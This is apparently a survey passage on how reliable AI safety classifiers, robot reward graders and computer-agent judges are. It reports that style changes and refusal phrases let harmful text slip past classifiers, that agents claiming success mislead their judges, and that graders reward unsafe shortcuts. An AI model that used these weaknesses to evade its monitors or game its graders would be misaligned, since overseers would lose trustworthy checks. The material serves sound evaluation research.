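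A text's style can also affect how well classifiers detect harm. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) retested four open safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 8B, on text in different styles. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that minor changes in style can substantially increase the share of harmful text that judges miss. People can exploit such weaknesses, so error rates measured on ordinary text may be lower than those on text written to evade a classifier.

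There is some evidence that students share these biases. In four of the five model families that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested, apologies shifted the smaller model's win rates more than the larger one's. They suggest that the small models may have learned this through distillation, but they didn't test this.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, identified a cause of error that can arise even when every label is correct. They tested nine safety classifiers and found that a refusal phrase could make a classifier pass a response that still contained harmful content. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, about half of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and every refusal is labelled harmless. Developers often take the safe examples from models trained to refuse and the harmful ones from models without that training. A student classifier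 can then get most of the labels right by recognising refusals, without learning to recognise harm.

This differs from the systematic label errors described earlier because even a perfect teacher wouldn't prevent it. The effect was strongest in classifiers trained on such data. It was weak in two trained on data from Aegis2, whose developers had added 5,200 safe responses that refused and also explained the harm or offered other help. Within a model family, smaller classifiers were generally more susceptible than larger ones. Neither study traced a bias from a particular teacher to its own student, so it is unknown how much of the bias is inherited.

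### How far people agree on harm

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, compared human and model judgements of harm. They had seven open models answer about 6,000 prompts, then selected 150 responses from each model for an audit. Two people and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged whether each of these 1,050 responses complied with a malicious request. The first person flagged 161, the second 103 and Gemini 163. The last column of the table is calculated from these totals and the agreement rates.

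| Judges compared | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 and person 2 | 92.6% | 0.66 | 93 |
| Person 1 and Gemini | 95.4% | 0.83 | 138 |
| Person 2 and Gemini | 92.6% | 0.67 | 94 |

Most of the agreement is about harmless responses. Of the 161 responses that the first person flagged, the second flagged only 93, or 58%.

Gemini's error rates therefore depend on which person counts as right. Judged by the first person's verdicts, it missed 14% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless ones. Judged by the second person's, it missed 9% and wrongly flagged 7.3%. Gemini agreed with the first person more often than the second person did, but this may only mean that Gemini and the first person have a similar threshold for calling a response harmful, so it doesn't show that Gemini is a better judge than the second person.

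Gemini then labelled all 41,944 responses, including the test set, and the researchers trained classifiers on its labels. The best classifier caught 87.6% of the test responses that Gemini had labelled harmful, and 74.9% of its flags matched Gemini's. These figures measure agreement with Gemini, and a classifier that matched Gemini perfectly would still flag too many responses by the second person's standard.

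Labels also depend on whether judges are asked about the prompt or the response. Across the collection, the source datasets' labels for the prompts matched Gemini's labels for the responses only 50.5% of the time, mainly because the models often responded safely to malicious prompts. A classifier that recognises malicious prompts well is therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant causes harm.

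People agree less on borderline cases. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix that a set of classifiers had rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. Six people labelled them without seeing the original labels. On the prompts that more than one person judged, their agreement (kappa) was 0.55. The new labels contradicted the original ones in 27.5% of cases, with changes in both directions.

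The researchers then trained the same student on the same prompts with each set of labels. The human labels raised its average F1 on other test data from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding a human description of what the user wanted raised it to 0.822. The 95% margin of error was about 0.012 for two other models in the study, so the first gain could be due to chance, but the combined gain of 0.022 is more convincing.

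The labels also reflect who the annotators were. Ferrao and colleagues used university students in their early twenties who had taken courses in language processing, and another group might have labelled some of the text differently. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that a prompt's content and people's demographic and psychological traits both helped predict how harmful they rated the prompt. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, women gave higher average harm scores than men.

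The instructions given to raters can also change their verdicts. In earlier work, Bai and colleagues asked people to choose the more harmless response, which probably favoured evasive answers. For Constitutional AI, they told people to prefer the response that engaged with the question if both were equally harmless. The harmlessness scores of the assistants trained on human labels were then much closer together than before, and the researchers suspect the new instruction was the reason.

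A distilled grader therefore approximates its teacher model's interpretation of one policy, not human judgement in general. A developer who reports the grader's agreement with people should say who those people were and what they were asked.

### When harm is rare

Suppose an assistant has 10,000 conversations, of which 1% are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, rates close to HaloGuard's benchmark results.

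| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged conversations (15%) are harmful. If 30% of all conversations were harmful, 89% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

This is why precision, the share of flags that are correct, can be far higher on a benchmark than in use. In the test by Cruz Filho and colleagues, 91% of the prompts were harmful, and at least 98.6% of the flags from each model in the table above were correct. If only 1% of prompts were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 13% for the teacher, 16% for the Qwen student and 7% for DistilBERT.

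Reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct much more than catching the last few harmful conversations does. In the example, catching all 100 harmful conversations would raise that share only from 15% to 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise it to 65%.

False alarms also distort comparisons over time. If a new version of the assistant halves the rate of harm from 1% to 0.5%, the number of flagged conversations falls only from 585 to about 543, because nearly all the remaining flags are false alarms. A developer who watched only the number of flags could miss most of the improvement, or a doubling of harm.

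### Correcting the estimated rate

The classifier flags 5.85% of the conversations, almost six times the true rate of harm. A developer who knows its error rates can correct for this. Sensitivity is the share of harmful examples that it flags, here 0.90, and specificity is the share of harmless examples that it passes, here 0.95. The flagged share is the sensitivity times the true rate, plus the false-alarm rate times the rest. Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges:

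true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1%.

Developers have to estimate both error rates from examples that people have labelled, and small mistakes in those estimates matter a lot when harm is rare. If the estimated false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the corrected rate of harm would be 2.2%, and if the estimate were 6%, the corrected rate would be below zero. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 harmless examples. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) therefore concentrates its human checks on harmless examples when violations are rare. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 human-checked examples for each system it compared and found that too few for a precise correction.

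The correction works better when the thing being measured is common. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied language models to 2,977 UK police incident logs. The models flagged signs of mental ill health in 29.4% of the logs, and a correction based on human review reduced that estimate to 22.9%, with a 95% interval of 19.4% to 26.7%.

The human-labelled examples must also resemble the data being corrected. Gemini flagged 15.5% of the responses in Mishra and colleagues' audit but only 3.7% of the whole collection, so the audit can't have been a typical sample. By the second person's verdicts, Gemini's false-alarm rate in the audit was 7.3%. Because this is higher than 3.7%, applying the formula to the whole collection would give a negative rate of harm.

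Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample, and the classifier judges both that sample and a much larger set of examples that nobody has labelled. The estimate, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes in an equivalent form, is

human rate in the sample + λ × (classifier's rate elsewhere − classifier's rate in the sample)

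λ sets the classifier's weight in the estimate. Suppose people find 12 harmful conversations in a random sample of 1,000, and the classifier flags 65 of the same 1,000 (6.5%). It flags 5.85% of other conversations, so the sample probably contains slightly more harm than usual. With λ = 0.15, the estimate falls from 1.2% to 1.2% + 0.15 × (5.85% − 6.5%), or about 1.1%. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average because any classifier bias affects both of its rates equally and cancels out.

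λ still affects precision. With 1% harm and the error rates in the example, human labels alone give a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. Setting λ to 1 increases it to 1.4 points, because false alarms add more noise than the classifier's correct flags remove. The best λ in this example is about 0.15. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) describes how to choose λ from the data so that the result is essentially never worse than using the human labels alone.

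The classifier saves few human labels when harm is rare. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the share of human labels saved is roughly R², the proportion of the variation in human verdicts that the classifier's verdicts explain. For the example classifier, that share is about 13% when 1% of conversations are harmful and about 72% when 30% are.

When harm is rare, a developer can get more from the classifier by using it to choose which conversations people review. In the example, reviewers could check all 585 flagged conversations and a random 1,000 of the rest. They would find 90 harmful conversations among the flagged ones and, typically, one in the sample. Scaling up the sample result to all the unflagged conversations and adding the 90 gives an estimated overall harm rate of about 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.9% to 1.4%. Reviewing 1,585 conversations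 chosen entirely at random would typically give an interval of 0.6% to 1.6%.

The sample of unflagged conversations is essential because a classifier's flags don't reveal the harm it misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge monitoring AI agents that handled transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the flagged share is zero, the correction formula can only give zero or less.

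## Grading unsafe actions by robots and computer agents

A grader checking a text for harm can read all of it, but a grader checking an action has only a record, such as video frames or screenshots, which may not show the harm. A robot can hit a glass between two frames or behind its own arm. Harm can also build up over many steps that each look harmless, as when a computer agent copies a private file, changes who can read it and then sends someone the link. If the task succeeds despite the harm, a grader that checks only the result gives full marks.

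### Success by an unsafe route

In *SAFESTAGE*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated robot that has to put a coffee can on a plate, but the can is supporting a white bottle. If the robot simply takes the can, the bottle falls, but an ordinary success check passes the attempt because the can still reaches the plate. The researchers call this an unsafe success. To do the task safely, the robot has to deal with the bottle first.

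Labelling pairs of images by how well they achieve the goal "put the can on the plate" gives a VLM little basis for ranking the careful attempt above the careless one. Partway through, it may even rank the careless attempt higher, because the can is already moving towards the plate while the careful robot is still handling the bottle.

SafeStage contains 97 simulated tasks of this kind. In 27 the hazard is present at the start, in 40 it arises while the robot is moving, and in 30 it remains after the robot has finished, as when a bottle is left too near the edge of a shelf. Ordinary programs grade the attempts using exact positions, speeds and contacts from the simulator, without a VLM or reward model. In tasks like the one with the can, an attempt counts as a violation if the robot moves the target enough to upset the other object before that object becomes safe. After each success, the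 simulation runs for five more seconds with the robot held still, in case something rolls away or tips over.

The accuracy of these programs can't show how well a learned grader would do, because they use information that a camera doesn't record and detect only the hazards that somebody wrote a rule for. They would still be useful for testing a learned grader, since both could judge the same simulated attempts. Luo and colleagues also report success and safety separately, rather than giving a single completion score. If a robot completes 60 out of 100 attempts but breaks a safety rule in 25 of those 60, its success rate is 60% and its safe success rate is 35%.

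### Whether robot graders notice setbacks

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 graders on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The robots ran learned policies, so their failures were natural. A label for each moment of a video records how much of the task is complete. If a robot puts a book on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over, the label drops back to zero.

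In this study, a "fall" is a one-second step in which the labelled state drops, whether or not anything physically falls. Accidents that don't affect the task aren't counted, so the study measures whether graders notice setbacks rather than danger. Still, a grader that misses the loss of something the instruction asked for will probably also miss damage that the instruction never mentioned.

Models proposed many of the events behind these labels. Annotators accepted or rejected the proposals and added events the models had missed. Seeing a proposed answer may have swayed the annotators, as with *RoboReward*'s test set.

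Of the 27 graders, 17 are trained and seven are general VLMs that the researchers queried directly with a fixed prompt. Two more, GVL and TOPReward, are methods for getting progress scores from a VLM without training it. GVL has the VLM estimate how complete the task is in each of a set of shuffled frames, while TOPReward uses the probability that the VLM gives to a statement that the task is complete. The last, Jev 1.14, returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers.

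On the 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, the attempt with the highest final score from GPT-6.1 Sol was the most complete one in 85% of cases. The figure was 75% for Flora-Rewarder, the best trained grader, and 38% for TOPReward, which is below the 44% expected from choosing at random. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora-Rewarder is about three tasks, too few to establish which is better.

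The table shows how many of 33 attempts that had achieved nothing by the end got full credit. Full credit means a final score at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task. The table also shows how many falls each grader caught and how many of its reported falls were real. The VLMs in the first two rows saw frames from the whole video in order.

| Grader | Type | Failed attempts given full credit | Falls caught | Reported falls that were real |
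|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Queried VLM | 15% | 24.4% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Queried VLM | 15% | 11.2% | 52.9% |
| TOPReward | Queried VLM | 58% | 50.3% | 11.1% |
| Flora-Rewarder | Trained | 18% | 47.2% | 17.2% |
| Robometer | Trained | 21% | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| ProcVLM | Trained | 58% | 46.5% | 12.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine, 3B | Trained | 58% | 40.1% | 13.5% |

The last column counts only the steps in which the labelled state changed. Of those, 9.8% were falls, so a grader that reported falls at random would be right 9.8% of the time. TOPReward was hardly better. In real use, all the graders would also raise false alarms on steps where nothing changed. GPT-6.1 Sol was usually right when it reported a fall, but it missed three quarters of the falls. When it was given only two neighbouring frames at a time, it caught 35.5% of the falls, and 32.6% of its reports were correct.

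Most falls came at the end of a failed attempt or after the robot dropped something. The graders were much worse at detecting the 54 falls that followed putting an object in the wrong place. A grader that reports falls at random on 30% of steps will catch 30% of every kind, so each grader's results have to be compared with how often it reports falls in general. Every queried VLM reported falls 10 to 36 percentage points more often than its usual rate after a drop or a failed release, but at most 4 points more often after a wrong placement. The VLMs that were given whole videos caught between 0% and 6% of the falls after a wrong placement.

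Some trained graders did better. Robometer and the smaller of two VLAC models were 19 points above their usual rates, but no trained grader caught more than half of the falls after wrong placements. Liang and colleagues point out that a drop looks like a setback, whereas a wrong placement looks like progress unless the grader checks the destination against the instruction. In one video, a robot put a product in the wrong basket and Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score to 100%. Many household hazards would also look like progress. For example, a robot that sets a hot pan on a plastic tray makes the same movements as one that sets it on the stove.

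A grader can help pick out finished attempts even if it misses nearly all falls. The 4-billion-parameter *RoboReward* student caught only 4.4% of falls, partly because it has only five possible scores and left its score unchanged on 73% of steps. But 93% of the attempts it rated in the top tenth were fully complete, compared with 47% of attempts chosen at random.

A common test of progress graders hides this weakness because it measures how closely their scores rise with time in successful videos. Liang and colleagues found that a score based only on elapsed time gets a perfect result on this test. In attempts that had setbacks or ended incomplete, the scores of 17 of the 27 graders usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

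### What the camera doesn't show

More than a third of the videos came from a camera that didn't show enough to judge the task fully. Of 26 graders, 24 were less accurate at telling progress from setbacks when they had a poor view of an attempt instead of a clear one. In one successful attempt, a robot put a bottle opener in a drawer and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt 100% from the front camera and 4% from the camera on the robot's wrist, which didn't show the inside of the drawer.

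In 22 videos, nothing relevant to the task was visible, but six of the seven VLMs reported progress in 55% to 99% of the steps when they compared neighbouring frames. This was partly because the prompt allowed only "closer" or "further" as answers. A developer who wants a VLM to indicate when nothing relevant is visible has to include that option in the prompt and check that the VLM uses it.

On a set of 205 clips, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 score for detecting falls rose from 0.35 with one camera view to 0.51 with three synchronised views. Training on the single view could not supply the information that the other two cameras added.

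### Why successful examples don't teach safety

Because public robot videos mostly show successes, they leave a gap that even correct labels can't fill. Suppose a grader's score is

score = progress − w × damage

where damage is 1 if the robot broke or spilled something and 0 if it didn't. If damage is 0 in every training video, the second term is always zero, so w = 0 fits the labels exactly as well as w = 10. Another million careful demonstrations would leave w just as undetermined, and its value in the finished grader would depend on whatever the base model had learned before. If the collection does include unsafe successes, and the labels record only whether the robot completed the task, training pushes w towards zero.

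Developers often make artificial failures by altering videos of successful tasks, but these show mistakes other than unsafe actions. ReWiND, for example, plays videos backwards to teach a grader that undoing the task should lower the score. Liang and colleagues object that when a robot really drops something, it falls forwards in time. Reversing a video also doesn't add a collision or a spill, and neither does shortening the video or rewriting the instructions, as *RoboReward* does.

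Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that reward models for robots need real examples of bad behaviour, including dangerous behaviour. These are harder to collect than bad text, which language models can easily produce in any quantity. A robot has to act out each failure, which takes time and may break something, and researchers usually discard the failures that do happen because they want expert examples for robots to imitate.

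One comparison tested three graders (ReWiND, GVL using GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine) against human rankings of real robot attempts. The graders ordered 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts as people did when the task was picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% when it was using tools. Guessing would get 50%. In a separate example, a robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three graders still gave high rewards.

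These results show that the graders are too generous, but a shortage of failure examples may not be the cause, since tool use may be harder to see and judge. Tian and colleagues tested this by adding examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Images from real failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding a reward for each moment of the failed attempt improved agreement by about 10%, even on tool use and pouring.

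To get those rewards, the researchers had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as a person had. The examples therefore contained human judgement as well as bad behaviour, and either could explain the gain. The examples also came from the same tasks as the test. The researchers changed only the prompt, so the result doesn't show what would happen if they trained a grader on failures.

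Tian and colleagues consider the objection that VLMs have already seen plenty of accidents on the internet, and reply that this footage rarely shows robots and doesn't come with a person's verdict on what the robot did wrong. They also consider the objection that the graders lack information about force, touch and sound, and reply that people judge these attempts well without it. The second reply is only partly convincing, because a person in the room may see more than the robot's cameras do, and the results with three cameras suggest that missing views explain some of the errors.

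Instead of collecting failures, developers could have graders report their uncertainty. But without recorded violations, developers can't measure what share of violations the graders miss or check whether the stated uncertainty is right. Formal safety rules like those in SafeStage don't require training examples, but it is hard to write rules for everything that can go wrong in a home.

### A test with several kinds of failure

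In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) trained a grader on failures collected in four ways: an operator guided a robot arm through mistakes by hand, a robot made its own mistakes while running a learned policy, a person acted out failures without a robot, and software generated failures in a simulated copy of the scene. They adapted Robometer separately to each kind of failure, using five to ten examples per task, and used the resulting graders to train a real robot arm on three tasks.

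The arm succeeded in 40% of trials on average with the original Robometer as the grader, and in 60% to 73% with the adapted versions. The version adapted using hand-guided failures had the highest success rate, but each version had only 60 trials, so the differences between the four sources could be due to chance.

Much of the gain came on the cup-stacking task. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and the original Robometer scored the scene at about 0.5 before the robot had done anything. Training against those scores cut the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%. This is a small case of overoptimisation, and the failure examples seem to have corrected it.

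Training on more failures didn't always improve the grader. With ten of the robot's own attempts per task, it ranked new attempts about as well as it did with five hand-guided attempts, but with twenty it did worse than the original Robometer. Simulated failures also began to worsen the grader's performance at 25 to 30 per task. The researchers trained for longer when they had more data, so the longer training, rather than the extra examples, may have caused these declines.

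The adapted graders were also given successful examples of these tasks, which the original wasn't. A version adapted only to successes would show how much the failures contributed, but the robot trials didn't include one. During training, the robot also received a human verdict on whether each attempt had succeeded, so the graders weren't its only source of feedback. When Thiruvenkadam and colleagues put the failures in GVL's prompt, the results hardly changed. They gave each example one overall score, which may be why they didn't see the gain that Tian and colleagues got by scoring each moment.

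All the labels in this experiment measured how much of the task the robot had completed. An attempt that poured the contents of a cup into a box but knocked something off the table could still have earned full marks. The results support collecting failed attempts to make a grader better at judging completion, but the experiment did not test whether the same approach works for judging harm.

### Computer agents that claim success

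Computer-use agents are models that operate software by clicking, typing and running commands. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language models (VLMs) as judges of 1,019 attempts by such agents at tasks on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Some attempts were 100 steps long. Three people independently judged whether each attempt had completed its task, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. For each attempt, the VLMs saw the last five screenshots and a text record of the agent's reasoning and actions.

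The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the human verdict 89.7% of the time. Its agreement fell to 69.7% on a subset of 284 hard cases, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. About 70% of the attempts in this subset were failures, so a judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have done about as well.

The judges passed failed attempts about three times as often as they failed successful ones, and two thirds of all errors were accepting an incomplete task. The table shows a few of the judges, along with a student model that Sun and colleagues trained and the model it started from.

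| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Hard failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 64.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.5% | 79.2% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (before training) | 98.9% | 59.9% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B (student) | 86.6% | 86.0% | 57.6% |

The judges seem to have relied mainly on the agent's own account. Changing which screenshots they saw moved their accuracy by less than half a point. Removing the text record lowered it by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. An agent that ends a failed attempt by announcing success can therefore mislead its judge without intending to. The text is still worth keeping, but a developer could ask the judge to confirm each required result in the screenshots.

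A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point better than the best judge alone, because the judges tended to make mistakes on the same attempts. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of attempts, but there was no way to tell from the votes which one.

These verdicts concern completion, and an agent can complete a task while doing something the user wouldn't want. The study's nearest measure of this is a human rating of how well the agent's actions matched the user's intent in each successful attempt. Judges were scored on their accuracy averaged across the two rating levels, so a judge that always gave the same rating would score 50%. GPT-5.5 did best among the leading judges, at 58.7%, and most of them gave nearly every attempt the higher rating. VLMs that can usually tell whether an agent finished its task are therefore much worse at telling whether its actions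 matched what the user wanted.

### Training a student on the judges' verdicts

To train OS-Shepherd, the student in the table, Sun and colleagues had several strong VLMs judge a large new collection of attempts and kept only those with nearly unanimous verdicts. They first trained the student on about 97,000 verdicts with written reasoning, then ran a second round that concentrated on failed attempts that looked like successes.

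The 9-billion-parameter student agreed with people on 86.1% of the attempts, up from 76.7% before training. It caught many more failures but also rejected more genuine successes, so part of the change is a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold alone wouldn't explain the results on the hard cases, where the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures rose from 55.9% to 61.9%. A 35-billion-parameter version did about equally well on the full set and slightly better on the hard cases.

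Even unanimous judges can be wrong. The student still passed 42% of the hard failures, and the data don't show how many of those mistakes came from its teachers. It was less accurate than the best VLMs but far cheaper. Sun and colleagues estimate that 51,200 verdicts, enough for one modest training run, would cost about $4,000 from Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 from the student.

### Warnings that come in time

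A safety monitor has to act before the harm happens, while a grader used for training can wait until the attempt is over. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on 438 short videos of household robots doing something dangerous. The videos came from a simulator or a video-generating model. People marked when the robot's movement first showed where it was heading, when the harm became unavoidable and when the harm happened. A warning counted as timely if it came after the first of these moments and at least 0.2 seconds before the second.

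| Model | Too early | In time | Too late | None before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54% | 22% | 15% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 15% | 9% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 14% | 19% | 29% |

InternVL3.5-8B did best, with a timely warning in only 22% of the videos. It reported a hazard at some point in 97% of them, but every video contained a hazard, so a model that always reported one in the first frame would reach 100%. Without safe videos, the test can't measure ordinary false alarms. The many early warnings suggest that false alarms would be common, and a robot that stopped for each one would get little done.

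The scores depend on which moment in the video the model picked, but the model also takes time to answer. Pu and colleagues built a monitor that screens the video with a small vision-language model and sends doubtful cases to a larger one. The monitor took 3.1 seconds on average, while many of the hazards developed within about one second. They argue that its tendency to warn early makes up for most of the delay. That may work when the danger builds slowly, but early warnings aren't reliable if they are early by luck.

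Most of the models in this test are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. They would still have to be tested on both safe and dangerous behaviour.

### From teachers to students

OS-Shepherd is the clearest example of distillation in this section because it was trained on other models' verdicts. *RoboReward* and Flora-Rewarder were trained partly on VLM labels and partly on human ones. Robometer was trained mainly on timestamps and recorded outcomes, so its results show what a trained grader can do but not what happens when a grader is trained to copy a VLM. The 27 judges in OSReward and the VLMs in HomeSafe-Bench could also provide labels for training a grader, but they were not used that way in those tests.

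Some of the AI labellers' limits apply to any reward model trained on their labels. If a camera doesn't show the harm, a reward model that sees the same video can't detect it either. VLMs that miss nearly all wrong placements would label most of them as progress, and a reward model trained on those labels would learn to reward wrong placements.

Leniency is easier to correct, because a developer can choose strict teachers and discard doubtful labels. OS-Shepherd caught more of the hard failures than 18 of the 27 general VLMs did. A small student model needn't inherit its teacher's delay in answering, because it can respond much faster. But it would still need labels that mark the right moment to warn, which a teacher that usually warns too early can't supply.

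It is also risky to infer a VLM's reliability from its student's performance. *RoboReward*'s student caught few falls partly because of its five-point scale, so this result is weak evidence about the VLM that helped to label its data. No experiment described here measures how well a distilled student recognises physical harm, since the evidence on students concerns completed tasks and the tests on physical hazards queried VLMs directly.

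### Errors over many steps

A grader that judges every step has many chances to be wrong. If it makes a mistake on 2% of steps, and the mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one mistake in n steps is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a grader is wrong on 2% of steps and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a run is 18% for 10 steps, 45% for 30 steps and 87% for 100 steps. To keep the chance for 30 steps down to 5%, the grader could be wrong on only 0.17% of steps. Real mistakes tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so fewer runs contain a mistake, but those that do contain more of them.

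False alarms add up over a run when a monitor stops the robot at the first sign of danger. With a false-alarm rate of 2% per step, the monitor would stop 45% of safe 30-step runs, and when unsafe runs are rare, nearly all its alarms would be false. But if a run contains one unsafe step, the chance of missing it is the grader's miss rate for that kind of step, however long the run is.

A developer could have the monitor raise an alarm only after two suspicious steps in a row. If the monitor's mistakes were independent from step to step, this would cut false alarms on safe 30-step runs from 45% to about 1%. But the monitor would miss any collision that shows up in only one step, and it is supposed to catch brief harm too.

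Liang and colleagues measured error rates well above 2%. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared neighbouring frames, it reported a setback in 8% of the steps where the robot was making progress. At that rate, 71% of runs with 15 such steps would include at least one false report. The specialised robot graders had a median error rate of 25%, which would put a false report in almost every run.

Training can tolerate far more errors than an alarm can, as long as the errors are random. In Müller and Kudenko's controlled experiment, labels still helped when 40% were wrong, though the agents also received a correct reward for finishing the task. Errors that depend on what the agent did often do more damage.

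Suppose a robot can pick up a can safely only if it first moves a bottle that would otherwise fall. A grader that never notices the bottle falling could still be right on 98% of all steps, because the bottle falls in only one of them. But it would make the same mistake every time the robot took the unsafe shortcut of picking up the can directly. The shortcut is also quicker, so a robot trained to finish sooner would learn to let the bottle fall.
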